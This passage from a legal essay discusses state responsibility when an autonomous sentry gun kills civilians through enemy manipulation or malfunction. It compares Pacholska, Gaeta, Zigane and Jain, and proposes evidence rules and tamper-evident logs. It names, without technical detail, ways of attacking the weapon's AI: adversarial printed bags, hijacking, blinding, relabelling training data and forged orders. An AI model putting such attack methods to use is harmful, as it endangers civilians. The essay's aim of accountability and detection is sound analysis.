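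In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) agrees that the state answers for its commanders' decisions to use such weapons, but thinks an honest and reasonable mistake may not be a breach. In Pacholska's example, villagers flee an attack at night, carrying machetes to defend themselves, and run towards an army base despite its warnings. The base's defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, human sentries confirm the threat and the commander orders the system to fire. If the commander took every feasible precaution, Pacholska thinks the state arguably broke no rule. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires by itself. The state has broken the rules on distinction and precautions in that case, because someone could have checked the target first.

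Pacholska relies partly on a commission that judged claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. In 2005 the commission looked for evidence that Eritrea had meant to shell civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully, and didn't treat the damage alone as enough. Pacholska admits that such rulings offer modest support.

In the bag version, Gaeta's reasoning implies that the deployer's state attacked civilians, however careful it was. Pacholska's reasoning implies the same if a person could feasibly have checked each target. The two views lead to different conclusions if an operator did check, saw a convincing image of a rifle and approved the shot.

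Pacholska's and Gaeta's views both have awkward results when an enemy is involved. On Pacholska's, a better trick makes the mistake more reasonable, so the families of people killed because of a very clever trick have the weakest claim. On Gaeta's, an enemy that wants to discredit the deployer's state can put it in breach of the law just by handing out bags. One solution would be for states to pay for the harm their weapons do without having to admit a breach. Pacholska notes that special rules of this kind exist for space objects, but that no general rule makes states responsible for their objects.

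The takeover is harder to fit into Gaeta's argument. She is writing about weapons that fail during an attack by the state that deployed them. Once hackers control the gun, they are the ones attacking, and they aren't acting for the deploying state. By her own test, the strike is attributable to the state the hackers work for. So under her argument, the deploying state is responsible for strikes by deceived or corrupted weapons, but not for a strike the enemy directed. It can still be responsible for failing to secure the control link, which is a different wrong and may call for less compensation.

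If the hackers belong to an armed group, there may be no state behind them that can pay. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, explains that a state is responsible for such a group's actions only if it controls the group. The International Court of Justice requires control over the particular violations, whereas the Yugoslavia tribunal thought a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions was enough. Showing that a foreign government ordered a particular hack would be very difficult. Zigane adds that any state may invoke another's responsibility for breaking the fundamental rules of the law of armed conflict, because those rules protect everyone's interests. In principle, another government could therefore object if the families' own government didn't, but states are reluctant to act against their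 allies.

### Telling manipulation from malfunction

All of this assumes somebody knows what happened. Manipulation can look just like an ordinary fault, and each version of the market example would leave different evidence.

| Version | What investigators might find | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Commands that no operator sent | An operator who denies sending them |
| Bag | The same printed pattern on everyone the gun shot | A model that happens to misread a popular bag |
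| Blinding | Washed-out camera images | Low sun or a dirty lens |
| Poisoning | Changed labels in the stored footage | A careless contractor |
| Guard | A recording of the forged message | A real order that headquarters now disowns |

An enemy will usually deny involvement and say that the weapon was badly made. A deployer has reason to claim manipulation even when it knows of none, because the claim lets it present a weapon's fault as an enemy crime. Gaeta worries that states will blame software that nobody can explain. Blaming an enemy is more persuasive, because it gives people someone to condemn. But a deployer may also hide a real manipulation, because admitting it would tell the enemy that the method works.

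An unsupported claim of manipulation is therefore weak evidence. Suppose autonomous weapons wrongly kill civilians in 100 incidents, 10 because of manipulation and 90 because of ordinary faults. If deployers claim manipulation in all 10 real cases and in 30 of the others, only 10 of their 40 claims are true.

Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, points out that prosecutors often can't identify who carried out a cyber operation, and that with autonomous technology there may be no human who had the guilty state of mind. A hijacked gun can present both problems if nobody can identify the hackers and the commander intended no harm. Somebody did murder the shoppers, but prosecutors lack the evidence to identify them.

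Because a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a criminal court should acquit the commander if manipulation is a reasonable possibility and would excuse the commander. That rule is right when someone may go to prison, but it is a poor one for compensation, because the deployer has the gun, the model and the footage, and the families have none of them. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state may rely more freely on inference when another state controls the place where the evidence lies. The families could make a similar argument. Heller already expects a state to show, before it uses an autonomous weapon, that the weapon does at least as well as soldiers. Asking the state to show afterwards what went wrong isn't much more of a demand.

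A deployer also has less reason to falsely claim manipulation if it must still show that it took reasonable care. A deployer that says someone relabelled the handcarts admits that an outsider could reach the footage, and must then explain why.

Good records would help an honest deployer as well as the families. Bo and colleagues think digital logs could make a strike easier to trace to the people behind it, though the opacity of trained models makes this harder. For the sentry gun, a useful log would include the images on which it fired, the version of the model, every command it received and every change to the training labels. The deployer could still edit the log after a massacre. To make such edits detectable, it could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the records. This wouldn't reveal any secrets, but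 it wouldn't help if the hackers had falsified the records before the deployer took the fingerprint.

States must investigate suspected war crimes and suppress other violations, but according to Bo and colleagues there are no universal guidelines for doing so, and states rarely publish the details. Some armies assess the results of every strike. Some also hold safety inquiries into technical mishaps, administrative inquiries into the wider facts, or criminal investigations. The choice could matter a good deal after the market deaths, because safety investigators might replace a faulty camera without asking who had been handing out bags, while criminal investigators might clear the commander and never examine why nobody had tested the model on handcarts. Bo and colleagues say that investigations normally start from the harmful incident and establish the facts before deciding who, if anyone,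 is responsible. Investigators who work in that order don't have to assume at the start that the cause was either enemy action or a technical fault such as a dirty lens.
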